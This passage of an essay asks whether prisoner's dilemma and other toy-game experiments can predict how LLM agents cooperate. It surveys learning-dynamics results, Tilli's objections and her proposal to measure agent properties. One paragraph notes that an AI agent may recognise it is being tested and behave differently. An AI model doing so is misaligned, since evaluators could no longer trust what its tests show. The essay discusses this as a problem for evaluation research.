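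It isn't clear how far this applies to cooperation. The studies of complicated games used random payoffs, while a public goods game has a simple structure in which every player faces the same choice. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* also acknowledges that real players would probably change how they learn during a game. No one seems to have shown chaos in a population of LLM agents, although Nowak and Sigmund found chaotic cycles of cooperation in an evolutionary simulation.

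Where chaos occurs, it mainly prevents forecasts of when cooperation will collapse. The share of time the population spends cooperating may still be predictable. Even without chaos, chance makes it impossible to predict when cooperation between two grim-trigger players will break down.

Milionis and colleagues prove in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) that in some games, no learning dynamics lead the players to a Nash equilibrium from every starting point. A complete list of a game's equilibria may therefore not describe what its players end up doing.

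*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) notes that the proof is narrow. It uses the strictest of several definitions of convergence and covers one game with three moves per player. That game is degenerate, meaning roughly that some of its payoffs tie exactly. Under a looser definition, play can count as convergent even if it keeps moving from one unstable equilibrium to the next. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has similar ties, for example between tit-for-tat and always-cooperate, and evolving populations circulate among its strategies. However, the theorem doesn't cover that game or show how often cooperation breaks down.

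### Can toy dilemmas tell us about advanced agents?

Even a model that passed all these tests might fail for more capable agents in more realistic settings. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* (2025), Cecilia Elena Tilli argues, for four reasons, that more prisoner's dilemma experiments with current language models are unlikely to help.

Games such as the prisoner's dilemma are too simple for their results to generalise well, but in more complex games it is hard to tell whether an agent is uncooperative or just confused. In GovSim, for example, the language models made mistakes in calculating sustainable catches.

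Current agents also react strongly to wording unrelated to the game's structure, and they have probably seen the classic games in training. The payoff-scaling results support this objection more clearly than any evidence available when Tilli wrote. Multiplying the payoffs can move one model's cooperation rate from 27% to 91%, so a rate measured at a single scale is weak evidence of how that model will behave at other scales.

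Her third reason is that agents weren't yet very strategic. If an agent cooperates because it hasn't noticed how to exploit its partner, people may wrongly expect its successors to cooperate too. This objection is likely to become outdated first. In the single-round games that Tewolde and colleagues ran, only the oldest of the six models still cooperated often.

An AI agent may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Renaming the moves "green" and "brown" can disguise which game is being played, but a prompt containing only payoffs and past moves still looks like an experiment.

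Tilli proposes studying the properties of agents instead of whole scenarios. She groups these properties into five kinds: basic motivations, such as altruism and spite; the ability to model oneself and others; communication and commitment; attitudes to norms; and strategic ability. Researchers would need to learn how each property affects the outcome when agents interact, and then measure how strongly a given agent has it. They can test a single property in many settings, which makes it easier to separate from the effects of wording or reasoning ability, and the tests may be harder for agents to recognise as tests. The experiment by Yadav and colleagues is close to this approach because it measures an agent's willingness to answer requests separately from its ability to make them.

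The proposal's weakness, as Tilli acknowledges, is that the results depend on choosing and defining the right properties. A property's effects may also change when it is combined with others. Willingness to forgive protects cooperation between two reciprocators, but if a defector replaces one of them, it can expose the other to exploitation.

For this reason she would keep simulations for testing hypotheses. Researchers would first measure the properties, then use them to predict what a group will do, and only then run the simulation. Suppose separate tests show that an agent defects by mistake in 1% of rounds, cooperates half the time after a one-sided defection, and always defects after a mutual defection. Cooperation should then break down in half of all pairs of such agents by about round 70. If half of the real pairs break down by round 20, the tests have missed something, such as a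 growing reluctance to forgive as defections accumulate in the record. Even a toy game would then have been useful, because researchers could go on to test for that directly.
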